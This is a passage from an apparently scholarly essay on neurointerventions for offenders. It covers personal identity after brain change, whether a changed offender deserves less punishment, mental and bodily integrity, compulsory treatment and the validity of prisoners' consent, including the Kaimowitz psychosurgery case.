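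One of the stories, about someone in a culture that supports terrorism, resembles the believer's. When this person changed for the better, 305 participants attributed the change to his true self and 88 to his surface self. When he changed for the worse, 189 attributed it to his true self and 210 to his surface self.

In the second experiment, people's idea of someone's true self depended on their own politics. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how far various changes showed a true self emerging. Liberals' ratings averaged 6.11 for changes in a liberal direction, such as coming to support environmental protection, and 4.89 for changes in a conservative direction, such as becoming religious. Conservatives' ratings averaged 5.57 for the liberal changes and 6.63 for the conservative ones. If surgeons changed the believer's mind, his former victims might well say that he had become his true self,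 and his comrades that he was no longer himself.

### Why these findings don't settle the question

Strohminger and Nichols say they aim to find out what ordinary people think about identity, and the experiments cannot show whether those people are right. Some participants may not have been thinking about numerical identity. Someone who says that a man without his psychopathy is "completely different now" may mean only that he is much nicer. Tobia makes the numerical question clearer by having two characters, Art and Bart, disagree about it, but he accepts that people who say Gage is no longer Gage could be exaggerating, as we do when we say "I'm not myself today".

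Tobia argues that if it is irrelevant to identity whether a change is for better or worse, then judgements about Gage are poor evidence, because the direction of the change influences them. Otherwise, he argues, philosophers need a different theory of identity.

The second option has an implausible consequence in a case like that of the man who made sexual advances to his stepdaughter after developing a tumour. If becoming much worse ends a person's existence but becoming better does not, the man with the tumour would not be the man his wife married. The man who recovered after surgery would be the same person as the man with the tumour, because he had only improved. He would therefore not be her husband, even if he was exactly as he had been before the tumour grew, and that is very hard to believe. The direction of a change may affect whether we welcome it or blame anyone for it, but it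 is a poor guide to whether the person has survived.

### If the old person is gone

If an operation changed an offender so much that he ceased to exist, it would resemble an execution, even though a living person remained. A country that had abolished the death penalty would have the same reasons to ban the operation. The state could not call it rehabilitation, because it would have replaced the offender instead of reforming him. The state also could not keep the new man in prison, since he would have committed no crime.

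Anyone who accepts a bodily theory will reject all of this, because the same human being exists before and after the intervention. They can still think that erasing most of someone's mind is a terrible thing to do to him. Severe dementia is terrible too, even if it doesn't replace one person with another.

### Does a less connected person deserve less punishment?

The more realistic possibility is that the offender survives but is less connected to the person who committed the crime. Tesink argues that he may then deserve less punishment. She imagines a man sentenced to ten years for violent crimes who accepts an intervention that greatly weakens his links with his past self. Following Parfit, she takes his blameworthiness to depend partly on those links. She also relies on a principle most penal systems accept, that punishment should never exceed what is proportionate to the crime and the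 offender's blameworthiness for it. The court set the sentence for the man as he was before the intervention, so if he is now less blameworthy, the rest of it may be too long and a court should reassess it.

Tesink thinks that even a modest loss of connectedness could greatly reduce culpability, because an intervention would target the traits that led to the crime. It might also change capacities that blame depends on, such as empathy, impulse control and the ability to recognise harm.

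This part of her argument is doubtful. Those capacities matter because a person is to blame only if he understood what he was doing and could have controlled himself, and both depend on what he was like at the time. A drunk driver who runs someone over is no less to blame once he sobers up. If a man's present capacities determined how much blame he deserved, a successful intervention would increase it, because he would now have more of the self-control and empathy that make people blameworthy.

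Her case therefore has to rest on the loss of connectedness, and its practical effect depends on how courts measure that loss. If culpability fell in proportion to the number of links lost, the man in the table who lost a tenth of them would serve nine years instead of ten. If a court relied on Strohminger and Nichols's participants, who thought that losing psychopathy would change someone by 73.6%, he would serve less than three. Nobody has proposed either calculation, and Tesink offers no formula. She allows that culpability might start to fall only when connectedness drops below some threshold. But without an agreed way to weigh values against memories, a court could not tell whether to take off a few months or most of the sentence.

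Some legal philosophers, including Michael Moore, hold that culpability is fixed at the time of the crime. Tesink replies that even so, the punishment would fall partly on the wrong person, because the man in prison is only weakly connected to the man who earned it. This reply will persuade only those who already think desert depends on connectedness. Someone who thinks it depends on numerical identity will say that the man in prison is the same man who committed the crime, although he has changed.

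### People who reform by ordinary means

If the argument works, it also applies to people who change through therapy, religion or growing older. Tesink largely accepts this, and notes that other writers have questioned long prison sentences on similar grounds. She suggests that interventions are a special case because a sudden change would probably destroy more links, whereas gradual therapy preserves more overlapping links for longer. But Holmen's example shows that a gradual change can keep the chain intact and still leave the man at the end as weakly connected to the man at the start as a sudden change would. If two prisoners end up equally different from the men who committed their crimes, it is hard to see why the one who changed in an afternoon should deserve less punishment than the one who took ten years.

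Many people think a prisoner who has truly reformed should go home early, so it isn't in itself an objection to Tesink's argument that it also covers therapy. A more serious difficulty is that people can also become disconnected from their past by getting worse. Suppose prison turns a frightened first offender into a brutal man who despises everything he used to care about. He is as weakly connected to the person who committed the crime as a reformed prisoner would be, so by Tesink's reasoning he should deserve the same reduction in punishment. She could accept that and say the state may still detain him because he is dangerous. But most people would probably feel that only the reformed man has any claim to leniency, which suggests they are responding to his improvement and not to his disconnection from the past.

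A court can take an offender's improvement into account without deciding whether he is partly someone else. It may release him because he is no longer dangerous, or out of mercy because he is sorry. Parole boards already consider danger, but Tesink rightly points out that danger is different from culpability. A board might keep a man in prison because he still seemed risky, even if he no longer deserved to be there. She also warns that boards accustomed to gradual progress may dismiss a sudden change as artificial.

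Offering the intervention only after the offender had served his sentence would avoid the problem. Tesink objects that this would delay his rehabilitation, leave other prisoners exposed to his violence in the meantime, and deny help to a man who wanted to be rid of his violent impulses. These objections are strong, especially in the case of the impulsive man. Most of the interventions he might be offered would change him so little that his sentence would hardly need adjusting anyway.

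A changed man who deserves less punishment may still owe his victims compensation. Tobia observes that even people who think Gage was no longer Gage may feel that he still owned the same house and owed the same taxes. Likewise, an offender could not reasonably keep his savings while refusing to compensate his victims because he is now a different man.

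## May a state impose it on people convicted of crimes?

Courts send people to prison without asking their permission. A prisoner loses his freedom of movement, probably his job and much of his family life, and his health may suffer. Many people who accept this would still object if a court ordered a prisoner to have a monthly injection he had refused. Douglas (2014) asked what could justify treating imprisonment and compulsory injections so differently.

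### The comparison with prison

Koi, Uusitalo and Tuominen (2017), in *Self-Control in Responsibility Enhancement and Criminal Rehabilitation*, summarise Douglas's position and agree with him that prison and neurointerventions raise similar ethical concerns. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Someone who commits a serious crime becomes liable to lose his freedom of movement. This means that the state does not wrong him by imprisoning him, even if he does not consent.
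2. Prison often does a person more harm than some neurointerventions would.
3. If a crime can cost someone one important right without his consent, it could presumably cost him another, unless the two rights differ in some relevant way.
4. The obvious candidate is the right to bodily integrity, a claim against interference with one's body without valid consent. But the features that are supposed to make it special are also present in imprisonment.
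5. There is therefore no good reason to require consent for every neurointervention and for no prison sentence.

The argument shifts the burden of proof to anyone who thinks bodily integrity deserves absolute protection. It does not show that any particular intervention is justified, since even a harmless injection is pointless if it does no good. Someone who is certain that forced injections are wrong, and who can find no relevant difference between them and imprisonment, might instead conclude that most prison sentences are wrong too.

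The second step works best if the injection replaces prison. If a court adds the injection to a ten-year sentence, it cannot defend the injection as less bad than ten years in prison, because the offender serves those years with or without the injection.

European law already allows exceptions to the right to bodily integrity. *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology* (Ligthart, 2025) explains that under the European Convention on Human Rights, even a slight interference with someone's body can infringe his right to private life. Swabbing the inside of his cheek without his consent does so, although it rarely hurts. But an infringement is not a violation if it is justified, and courts allow police to take blood for DNA analysis if they need it as evidence of a crime. Unlike the ban on torture and on inhuman or degrading treatment, the general right to bodily integrity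 is not absolute, so whether a state may interfere depends on how serious the interference is and whether the state's reasons are good enough.

### How serious is the interference with the body?

Interfering with someone's body could mean putting something into it, touching it, or altering it from outside, as radiation alters DNA. The main neurointerventions differ in whether they do each of these.

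| Intervention | Does something enter the body? | Does anyone or anything touch it? | How does it alter the brain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implanted electrodes | Yes, surgeons open the skull and usually put a battery unit in the chest | Yes | Mainly near the electrodes |
| Weak current through the scalp (tDCS) | Only the current | Yes, the electrodes | Mainly in the target region |
| Magnetic stimulation | Only the magnetic field | Not necessarily | Mainly in the target region |
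| Injected drug | Yes, a needle and the drug | Yes | Throughout the brain |
| Pill that the offender swallows himself | Yes, but he puts it there | Nobody else touches him | Throughout the brain |

Brain surgery is the most serious of these, but once the electrodes are in place, each pulse changes only a small group of cells. A device that responds automatically to the person's brain activity might even come to seem part of his body, as a pacemaker does, though that would be much less plausible if an official could adjust it.

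Magnetic stimulation is harder to judge. The coil doesn't have to touch the person's head, and an ordinary brain scan also exposes the brain to magnetic fields. If only the physical change mattered, a court would need little more reason to order stimulation than a scan. Most people would think the court needed a much stronger reason, because stimulation is meant to change how the person feels and behaves.

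This can be explained without appealing to a separate right over the mind. Making a tiny alteration to a heart valve that stops a person's blood from circulating is much worse than making an equally small one that has no effect. How seriously someone has interfered with an organ depends partly on how its function is affected. The brain's functions include thought, emotion and self-control, so direct effects on these should count too. Later and more distant consequences, such as losing friends who preferred the old personality, seem less relevant to bodily integrity, although they may still be harms.

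This reasoning has the awkward consequence that the better an intervention works, the more serious an interference it is, because it changes the mind more. Yet if a surgeon repaired a faulty heart valve against the patient's will, the wrong would lie in the operation, and the better circulation would hardly make it worse. Using a current to give the impulsive man the restraint he had always wanted might be similar. But while doctors know what a heart is supposed to do, there is much less agreement about what a person ought to care about, so a state that made the callous man sympathetic could less easily claim to have only repaired a fault.

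The comparison also leaves out what officials would have to do to someone who resisted. The violent forensic patients described earlier had ten sessions of stimulation each. If a man fought it, staff would have to restrain or sedate him for every session, which could easily be a worse assault than the stimulation.

### A right over one's own mind

If people object mainly to what an intervention does to the mind, it may be simpler to protect the mind directly. The legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel proposed a right to mental self-determination, which would forbid others from severely interfering with someone's mind by undermining his control over it or exploiting weaknesses he already has. In the passages Ligthart quotes, they argue that a person's mind makes him who he is even more than his body does, so anyone who thinks people own their bodies has a strong reason to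 think they own their minds too.

Nobody has much control over their own mind. People cannot decide to believe something or to forget an insult, and most thoughts just occur to them. They can more reasonably ask others to leave their minds alone, but teachers, advertisers and friends change people's minds all the time. A right to mental integrity therefore needs a way to separate the interferences that matter from the rest.

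Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed that the right should cover only unauthorised interference that acts directly on the brain's signals and causes harm. Ligthart thinks this would protect people less than the law already does. The European Court of Human Rights has accepted that a well-founded fear of violence can engage the right, and that a newspaper can damage someone's psychological integrity by defaming him. Neither involves direct action on the brain. Requiring harm also has a strange result. If officials secretly passed a current through a man's brain to make him happier or less aggressive, without damaging him, they would not have infringed his right.

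Ligthart therefore favours a right against any significant interference with the mind without consent, even if it is indirect or harmless. Trivial effects would not infringe this right, just as making the hairs on someone's arm quiver by waving a hand nearby does not infringe the person's right to bodily integrity. On this account, forcing the callous man to have a treatment that made him care about other people would infringe his right, even if everyone thought he had improved.

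It would not necessarily violate the right, though. A state may infringe the right for an aim such as preventing crime, provided the law allows this and the interference is necessary and proportionate. The state needs better reasons if a treatment works so directly that the person has little chance to reflect on the change, or if it harms him, for example by making him anxious or depressed. Some treatments might also breach an absolute right, such as freedom of thought, and no public benefit could justify those.

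Mental integrity is a better answer to Douglas than bodily integrity because it explains why an intervention that barely touches the body could still be serious. It may not be a complete answer, since the right Ligthart describes has exceptions and prison can also damage the mind.

### Is it worse to change a mind on purpose?

Prison is bad for many people's mental health, and courts know this when they pass sentence. Some philosophers conclude that it is inconsistent to accept prison but reject neurointerventions on the grounds that they affect the mind. David Birks and Alena Buyx reply that the mental effects of prison are usually side effects, whereas a neurointervention is intended to change the mind. If intended harm is harder to justify than harm that is merely foreseen, neurointerventions are open to an objection that prison is not, even if both do equal damage. Shaw suggests that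 mental effects may lie on a spectrum from side effects to intended results, and may be harder to justify the closer they are to being intended.

Ligthart doubts that the law should give intention this role. Under human rights law, a state has to show that an interference pursues a legitimate aim, so the interferences it can justify are typically intentional. A right that covered only intended effects would also leave people unprotected against serious side effects. If the state compelled a man to take anti-libidinal drugs and he became depressed or emotionally disturbed, his right to mental integrity would not cover this because nobody had intended it.

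Intention affects what the state is doing to a person. Someone who loses his confidence in prison is harmed by a bad environment, which the state could improve while still keeping him there. If the state uses a treatment to change what he cares about, that change is the purpose of the treatment. But it would be odd to say that a prisoner who became paranoid in his cell has less to complain about than one whom a drug made calmer. The excuse that the harm was unintended also gets weaker the longer the state has known about it and done nothing.

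Intention also cannot be the whole difference because prisons intend to change minds when they run courses on anger or the effects of crime, and few people regard a compulsory course as a grave violation. People seem to worry about intentionally changing someone by a method that gives him no chance to argue. Shaw's own account of the right to mental integrity fits this, because it refers to intentional interference by "nonrational means".

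This combination distinguishes a forced injection from an ordinary prison sentence, and it gives the state a reason to prefer education and therapy when they would work equally well. But it may not give the impulsive man a reason to prefer five years in a cell, where his mind may deteriorate without anyone intending it, over a drug that would help him act on his own judgement.

### Does compulsory treatment show disrespect?

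A further objection is that compulsory treatment handles the offender like a faulty machine. Koi and colleagues report Shaw's argument that a state that altered offenders' brains to give them its preferred values would be using them as a means of reducing crime. Shaw is more sympathetic to improving offenders' understanding and self-control with their informed consent, because they would still decide for themselves how to behave.

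The objection depends on what respect requires, and Holmen (2021), in *Respect, Punishment and Mandatory Neurointerventions*, examines three accounts. Under the first, a punishment is disrespectful if it damages a person's capacity to reason and to direct his own life. Prolonged solitary confinement and drugs that leave prisoners in a stupor would therefore be wrong. But Holmen points out that a treatment could remove one desire, such as a sexual desire for children, without making the person less able to choose among his other desires. Removing a desire strong enough to interfere with his reasoning could even make him more autonomous.

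This reply is convincing for the man with unwanted urges, but the first account seems too permissive as a general view of respect. Suppose a government altered a dissident's brain so that he no longer wanted free elections. He could still reason and choose among his remaining desires, but few people would say the government had respected him. It seems to matter which desires a state removes and whether the person endorsed them.

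In the second account, Zachary Hoskins argues that people are always capable of moral reform and that punishment should not get in the way of it. Holmen replies that some treatments might help people reform. Recognizing that one has done wrong can require sustained attention, and a meta-analysis of studies from 15 countries found that 26.2% of adult prisoners had ADHD, about ten times the rate in the general population. Medication might make it easier for prisoners with ADHD to think about what they had done. Stimulants might also give some of them the energy to try to change, although Holmen acknowledges the evidence for this needs confirmation.

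On the third account, respect requires the state to treat a competent adult as if it could not see into his mind. Christopher Bennett develops this idea from Ian Carter's work. Once a court knows that an offender meets the basic conditions for responsibility, it should sentence him for what he did and not investigate which mental traits made him do it. On this view, compulsory anti-libidinal treatment is disrespectful because it depends on such an investigation. Bennett allows exceptions if the consequences of leaving someone untreated would be "too awful".

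Holmen has three replies. Courts consider these treatments mainly for people who may do serious harm, so Bennett's exception might cover most of the cases in dispute. The principle would also stop a court from protecting a vulnerable offender. If a man's childhood trauma made it likely that prison would cause a severe stress reaction, the judge would have to ignore this in sentencing him, unless the man agreed to let the court use the information. Finally, a state could satisfy the principle by giving the same drug to everyone convicted of causing serious bodily harm, without asking why any of them had done it.

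The last reply may work against Bennett's principle, but the policy would be bad. A drug that reduced anger might help the impulsive man. The callous man and the believer could be guilty of the same offence without having been angry, and they would suffer the side effects without benefit. A court can't limit the treatment to people it is likely to help without looking into their minds.

Holmen concludes only that these three accounts of respect do not rule out every compulsory neurointervention, and accepts that others might. His replies are strongest for treatments that help someone reason or reform, and give little support to an implant like Jack's, which only makes him harmless.

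### A duty to become reliable

The arguments for compulsion so far have mostly been replies to objections. *Punishment as Moral Fortification and Non-Consensual Neurointerventions* (Theofilopoulou, 2019) offers a positive case based on Jeffrey Howard's theory of punishment. Howard argues that people have a duty not to violate others' rights, and a second duty to keep themselves able to fulfil the first. Someone who knows that he becomes violent under stress, for example, may have to get counselling or change the way he lives. If he breaks a just law, he shows that he has neglected this second duty, and the state may enforce it by strengthening his moral powers. These include his understanding of what justice requires and his willingness to act on it.

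Theofilopoulou gives three reasons why the state may step in. It has to protect other people's rights and maintain the trust on which social cooperation depends, and the offender himself has an interest in being able to cooperate with others. She argues that if a neurointervention is the only or the best way to achieve these things, these reasons support it just as they support therapy or education.

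To explain why this would not violate the offender's liberty, she borrows an example from the philosopher Victor Tadros. I hire a hit man to kill you, and you can save yourself only by using me as a shield. You may do so, because I created the threat and have a duty to avert it. In her version, you can save yourself by pulling a lever that injects me with a drug, which gives me enough empathy to call off the hit man. It seems permissible to pull the lever, even though this interferes with my mind without my consent. It would not be permissible if I had only hired someone to steal your chewing gum. She therefore restricts compulsory neurointerventions to very serious crimes, and to cases where less intrusive methods are unlikely to work well or quickly enough.

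The example shows that a person's right to mental integrity can give way in an emergency, when the hit man is already on his way, the victim is known and the drug is certain to work. A sentencing court usually deals with someone who has finished committing his crime, and it can only estimate what he will do next. As the earlier calculation for sexual offences illustrates, most of the people it compelled to undergo an intervention might never have reoffended anyway. They may owe their past victims a great deal, but none of them has another crime under way that he could be made to stop.

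Theofilopoulou could reply that the duty to become reliable does not depend on an imminent attack. Someone who has badly injured a stranger may owe other people some assurance that he will not do it again, even if he probably wouldn't. This is plausible, and would explain why a court can make him attend therapy. However, how much assurance a treatment provides depends on how well it works. Her case for drugs that raise serotonin relies on studies linking SSRIs to lower aggression, but the later sertraline trial found no overall reduction in violent offending. Her theory requires a treatment that can be expected to strengthen the offender's moral powers, so at present it would justify very little compulsion.

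She also has to explain why this isn't indoctrination. Her example is David, who has assaulted transgender people and leaves prison with his views unchanged. If the state indoctrinated him, he would stop, but he could not say why such attacks are wrong. If deep brain stimulation increased his empathy, he could see things from his victims' point of view and give good reasons for not attacking them. Her test is whether an intervention strengthens a moral capacity or implants a particular belief or desire.

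This is a useful test, but increasing empathy may not pass it as easily as she suggests. Making someone feel more for other people gives him new desires, and the state would choose the treatment because it expected those desires to outweigh his existing ones. No one has shown that stimulation can increase empathy in a man like David. Theofilopoulou accepts that many offenders would need extensive therapy and education, and that for some a drug would not be enough.

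### An exception for severe psychopathy

Consequentialists judge what is right by its results, but those who care most about freedom can defend a more cautious rule than allowing compulsion whenever it would prevent enough crime. People are bad at predicting consequences and tend to favour their own side, so they may do better by following a simple rule than by weighing the consequences in every case.

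The state could ban neurointerventions even for prisoners who want them, allow them only with consent, or impose them. A ban and a consent requirement would both protect the freedom of prisoners who refuse, but requiring consent would also help prisoners who want to change, their families and their potential victims. Compulsion might protect still more potential victims, but it would take away prisoners' freedom to decide what sort of person to be, which is arguably more important than freedom of movement. Since education and better prisons could reform many offenders without taking away that freedom, the consequentialist has reason to prefer requiring consent.

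Some offenders with severe psychopathy might be an exception. Suppose that education and therapy did not help them but a safe treatment would. Ordinary rehabilitation would then not protect their potential victims. The treatment might also make the offenders freer, if it gave them enough self-control to act on their long-term interests and enough empathy to understand what they were doing to others. It would have to leave them to form their own values, as a good education does. Under these conditions, the argument goes, compulsory treatment would give them abilities that most people already have.

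The conditions are hard to meet. People with psychopathy vary widely and diagnosis is imprecise, so the state would treat some people by mistake. A callous man might still be free to choose his values after a small rise in empathy but not after a large one, and nobody can say how large a rise is too large. There is also little evidence that any treatment works on callous people.

The exception also conflicts with the reason for having a rule, which was that people calculate badly case by case. Officials would have to make such calculations to decide who is severely psychopathic and beyond the help of education. They would probably be under pressure to count difficult prisoners as untreatable, especially if therapy was expensive. A consequentialist could keep the exception in theory and still oppose any law that allowed officials to use it.

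### Should a court choose the treatment?

Koi and colleagues argue that even if compulsion is sometimes justified, a criminal court may be the wrong body to order treatments meant to improve self-control. They accept that poor self-control contributes to crime and that drugs such as methylphenidate can improve self-control. But people who seem very self-controlled often do well because they avoid temptation. In a well-known experiment, many of the children who managed to wait before eating a marshmallow did so by singing, turning away or trying to sleep. Adults who take ADHD medication also need routines and surroundings that help them.

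A drug that works well for someone with a home and a regular job may do little for a man who sleeps in a different place every week. Many offenders have neither a home nor a regular job. Koi and colleagues report that 12–14% of Finnish prisoners have no fixed address and that 90% have had a mental or neurological diagnosis. And some crimes, such as a political murder planned for months, have nothing to do with poor self-control.

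Koi and colleagues' argument against court orders has three premises. A medical intervention counts as rehabilitation only if it is reasonably likely to benefit the person. A treatment for self-control is likely to benefit him only if his circumstances let him build the necessary habits. Courts are badly placed to assess or change those circumstances. They conclude that a court that orders such a treatment is not engaged in rehabilitation, and they think the order serves none of the other purposes of criminal justice either.

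A court could take advice from doctors and social workers, as many already do. But Koi and colleagues worry that an offender may not trust a doctor acting for the court, and that sentences are rigid. If a court orders five years of medication and it proves useless after one, the offender would still have to take it for another four.

The second worry seems easier to address than the first, because a law could require regular reviews and let doctors stop the treatment. It would be harder to get an offender to speak frankly to someone whose report might keep him in prison. Koi and colleagues would let a court order only an assessment by a mental health practitioner. The patient and the medical staff would then decide on any treatment, and the staff could impose it only under the rules that apply to everyone else.

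This is a good proposal for the impulsive man, whose problem may well be medical. It doesn't cover every neurointervention, because an injection that lowers testosterone works whether or not a man has a settled home. It also wouldn't satisfy someone who wants protection from the callous man, who may have no illness that allows doctors to treat him against his will and would probably decline their help.

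### Just states and actual ones

Some critics think philosophers do harm merely by discussing these questions. Ryberg (2021), in *Neurointerventions and crime prevention*, considers the objection that the debate treats crime as a fault in the brain. Legislators decide what counts as a crime, and in one study more than 90% of a group of London males admitted to at least one act that could have led to a conviction. It would be absurd to offer a brain implant to someone who steals because he has no money to feed his children.

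Ryberg agrees about the thief and about the importance of social causes, but he replies that these are reasons to prefer other ways of preventing crime, not reasons to stop debating this one. He also rejects the complaint that the subject is too hypothetical, because some states already use anti-libidinal drugs and it is better to think about a new technology before anyone can use it.

A more practical worry is that politicians might misunderstand or misuse philosophers' conclusions. Ryberg does not think this justifies abandoning the subject either, but he accepts that people who write about it have some responsibility for the effects of their work. The danger is real because most arguments for compulsion come with conditions, and a minister who wants to look tough on crime could quote the conclusion without them.

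Those conditions describe a state that punishes only serious wrongs, convicts the right people and uses treatments that work. Theofilopoulou says her argument does not establish that compulsion is permissible all things considered, mainly because the real world does not meet these conditions. She mentions the danger of giving unjust states more power. A law that lets courts treat violent offenders would still be available to the next government, which might criminalise other conduct. When doctors used brain implants to "treat" homosexuality, many countries also punished it as a crime, so a court could have called the procedure rehabilitation.

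An actual state might also fail to try gentler methods first. Theofilopoulou would allow compulsion only if education and counselling were unlikely to achieve enough. But a government could meet this condition by running bad prisons. If it provides no therapy, no help with housing and no treatment for ADHD, an injection may be the only remaining way to stop a prisoner from reoffending. The government's own neglect would then have given it a reason to compel him. Before ordering the injection, a court should therefore ask what the state has already offered him.

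## Does the offender's agreement make it acceptable?

Many objections to compulsory treatment don't apply if the offender agrees to be treated. Surgery that would be an assault on an unwilling adult usually isn't one if the adult consents. Consent can make a similar difference in European human rights law. In *Bogumil v Portugal*, surgeons had removed a packet of cocaine that a man had swallowed. The European Court of Human Rights considered that the surgery would have raised no issue under the ban on ill-treatment if he had given informed consent, as the government said he had.

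An offender can sign a consent form without giving valid consent. *The various faces of vulnerability* gives three requirements: the person must have appropriate information, be competent to decide, and choose voluntarily. A man's consent fails the first requirement if nobody tells him that an injection may weaken his bones, the second if he is too confused to understand the doctor, and the third if a guard has threatened to beat him unless he signs. Doctors can often help prisoners meet the first two. It is harder to say whether a prisoner's choice is voluntary, because the state that offers him the drug also decides when to release him.

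### An experiment in Michigan

*Kaimowitz v. Department of Mental Health for the State of Michigan* (1973), a Wayne County Circuit Court case, concerned a man known as John Doe. In 1955 another court had committed him to a state hospital as a "criminal sexual psychopath". He had been charged with murdering and then raping a student nurse at a hospital where he was a patient, but he never stood trial.

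Seventeen years later, two doctors at a state clinic got public money to compare two treatments for uncontrollable aggression in 24 such patients. The treatments were surgery on the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain involved in emotion, and cyproterone acetate, a drug that counteracts male hormones. Doe was the only suitable candidate for surgery. He signed a consent form, and so did his parents. One committee approved the science, and a second, made up of a law professor, a priest and an accountant, approved the consent. The doctors planned to put electrodes into his brain in January 1973.

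Kaimowitz, who brought the case on Doe's behalf, heard of the plan and told a newspaper. After the publicity, the state stopped the funding and the doctors gave up the experiment. The judges ruled that Doe's detention was unconstitutional and ordered his release. However, The Harvard Crimson's *The Brain on Trial* reported that he did not feel ready to return to society and was having further treatment at another state hospital. The judges still decided the question of consent because nothing prevented someone from reviving the experiment.

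The judges held that a mental patient whom the state detains against his will cannot give valid consent to experimental psychosurgery, and that a parent or guardian cannot give it for him. Staff had made nearly every important decision for the patient, Doe, for 17 years, and the judges thought that life in an institution had reduced his capacity to make this one. They also reasoned that too little was known about the surgery for anyone to make an informed choice about it. Finally, they found that his choice was not voluntary, because his release might depend on pleasing the people who asked him. He needed their permission even to have a lamp in his room or a picnic with his family, and he had agreed to the operation partly to show that he was cooperative.

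The argument about knowledge seems too strong. People who aren't confined volunteer for treatments with unknown effects, and they can understand that the effects are unknown. The argument about voluntariness is better, and it survives the defendants' objection. They pointed out that thirteen other patients at Doe's hospital had written to say that they did not want the surgery, which suggested that patients there were free to choose. The court replied that nobody had shown how those refusals came about, or that anyone had tried to obtain these patients' consent. The refusals also don't prove that Doe agreed freely, because he may have given in to pressure that the other patients resisted.

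The judges also relied on the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech. They reasoned that the freedom to express ideas would be meaningless without the freedom to generate them, and noted that psychosurgery often dulls emotion and memory. This is a good reason to stop a state from imposing the operation, but it is less clear why a man's own freedom of thought should prevent him from choosing it.

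The ruling is narrow. The Wayne County Circuit Court accepted that patients in institutions can consent to ordinary surgery, but said that consent needs closer scrutiny when a procedure is experimental, dangerous and intrusive. Consent to a monthly injection that wears off is much easier to accept than consent to the destruction of part of the brain. California was more permissive even about psychosurgery. Under a law described in the California Court of Appeal's *Aden v. Younger*, a detained patient who wanted the operation could have it on certain conditions, including written and witnessed consent. The patient could withdraw consent at any time, but doing so after the operation would not undo it.

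### Take the drug and leave prison earlier

Most proposals concern prisoners who, unlike Doe, have a release date and could leave sooner if they accepted treatment. Suppose the man with unwanted urges is serving a fair six-year sentence for a sexual offence in a decent prison. The state offers to release him after four years if he takes an anti-libidinal drug.

The prisoner may dislike both options, but that doesn't make his choice involuntary. A cancer patient who has to choose between chemotherapy and an early death can still consent to chemotherapy. Coercion normally involves a threat to make someone worse off than he is entitled to be. A robber who demands money at gunpoint makes such a threat, because his victim is entitled to keep both his money and his life. If the prisoner refuses the drug, he serves the six years he would have served anyway, so the offer gives him another option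 without taking anything away.

This defence fails if the sentence is excessive. Suppose the offender deserved four years and the court gave him six. If the state offers to release him after four on the condition that he accepts the intervention, it is demanding something in return for a release it already owes him. A thief who offers to sell a stolen bicycle back to its owner does much the same. The owner may understand the deal perfectly and be glad to get the bicycle back, but his agreement does not excuse the thief.

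Inhuman prison conditions have a similar effect. If a prisoner would accept almost anything to get away from the men who beat him, his consent is weak evidence of what he thinks of the drug. Holmen (2021), in *Neurointerventions and Informed Consent*, sets such cases aside by assuming that sentences are of a defensible length and that prisoners face no greater risks to their health and security than average members of the public. He says many neurointerventions could quite easily be a lesser evil than actual prisons.

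An unjust state should shorten the sentence or improve the prison, including for prisoners who refuse the drug. It should not simply withdraw the offer, because that would leave prisoners in the same bad prison with one fewer way out.

Even with a fair sentence and a decent prison, the offender's agreement does not make the intervention acceptable if the offer changes what happens to people who refuse. Suppose a parole board would have released the man after four years without any drug. Once the drug is available, the board may take his refusal as a sign of danger and keep him for the full six. The drug's existence has then left him worse off, because he can no longer leave after four years without taking it. Officials could check for this by comparing how long men who refuse stay in prison with how long similar men stayed before the programme began. If the men who refuse now stay longer,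 the programme is punishing refusal, even if its rules forbid that.

### Two kinds of vulnerability

In *The various faces of vulnerability*, Sjors Ligthart, Emma Dore-Horgan and Gerben Meynen distinguish two reasons why prisoners need special protection. Prisoners are situationally vulnerable because they are in the authorities' power, and many are also pathogenically vulnerable because of problems such as mental illness, addiction or brain injury. According to a review the paper cites, one or two in ten detainees have had a fairly serious head injury, and another three or four in ten may have had a milder one. Prison may also weaken self-control, with some effects appearing after three or four months.

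Situational vulnerability lasts as long as the detention, and the European Court of Human Rights takes it into account when assessing consent. In one case, medical staff catheterised a Hungarian driver to test for alcohol and drugs, and the court doubted that he had any real choice while under police control. In another, a prisoner in Turkey stopped resisting a gynaecological examination after officials persuaded her. Persuasion does not normally invalidate consent, but the court could not be certain that hers was free and informed.

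Three legal scholars have suggested presuming that prisoners cannot voluntarily consent to medical procedures that prison authorities initiate. The Committee for the Prevention of Torture, a European monitoring body, similarly worries that prisoners and patients may "acquiesce rather than consent" to surgical castration if the only alternative may be indefinite confinement.

The procedures in the two court cases differ from most treatment, however, because neither was meant to help the person who underwent it. The police wanted evidence, and the Turkish government said it was protecting guards from false accusations of rape. The man with unwanted urges, by contrast, may have wanted help for years before his arrest. A presumption against consent would protect other prisoners from pressure, but he should be able to rebut it, for instance by showing that he asked for the drug before anyone offered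 him anything in return.

Vulnerability can also be a reason to offer treatment. The state has a duty to look after prisoners because it has put them in its power, and treating a prisoner's mental illness makes him less vulnerable. Refusing him a treatment he wants because he is too vulnerable to choose would be paternalistic. Bublitz and Merkel's right to mental self-determination also supports his choice, because it includes the freedom to change one's own mind with drugs or brain stimulation. On this view, freedom of thought, which the Michigan judges used to overrule a patient's choice to change his brain, can also support such a choice. Ligthart and his co-authors do not propose a way to weigh the two sides.

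### A right to be offered treatment

In *Do Criminal Offenders Have a Right to Neurorehabilitation?*, Dore-Horgan goes further, arguing that offenders have a moral right to be offered a neurointervention if it is safe, affordable, and part of the most effective way to rehabilitate them. She doesn't discuss whether the state may impose one.

She gives three grounds for this right. The first is that prison can leave people less able to control themselves, make decisions or get on with others. This damage is not part of the sentence, so the state owes prisoners the most effective affordable protection against it, which may one day include drugs that help people withstand stress.

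Her second ground is hope. Courts in Germany and Strasbourg hold that even the worst offenders must have a realistic chance of release, and Dore-Horgan adds that this chance should not depend on superhuman effort. If ordinary rehabilitation has failed and a drug would help, withholding it may leave the prisoner with no real hope. The third ground is compensation. Childhood poverty is linked to changes in brain development that may weaken self-control. If the state's failures contributed to someone's crime in this way, she thinks it owes him help, including biological help if that is part of the most effective remedy.

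She describes three prisoners who have tried conventional programmes without success. Adam is impulsively violent, Denis has abused minors and cannot control his sexual thoughts about them, and Larry is a murderer who feels little empathy. They roughly match the impulsive man, the man with unwanted urges and the callous man, and the right would help them to very different degrees. Denis could ask for an anti-libidinal drug today. After the sertraline trial, it is hard to say which drug Adam should ask for, unless he has a condition such as ADHD. The treatment Larry would have a right to does not yet exist.

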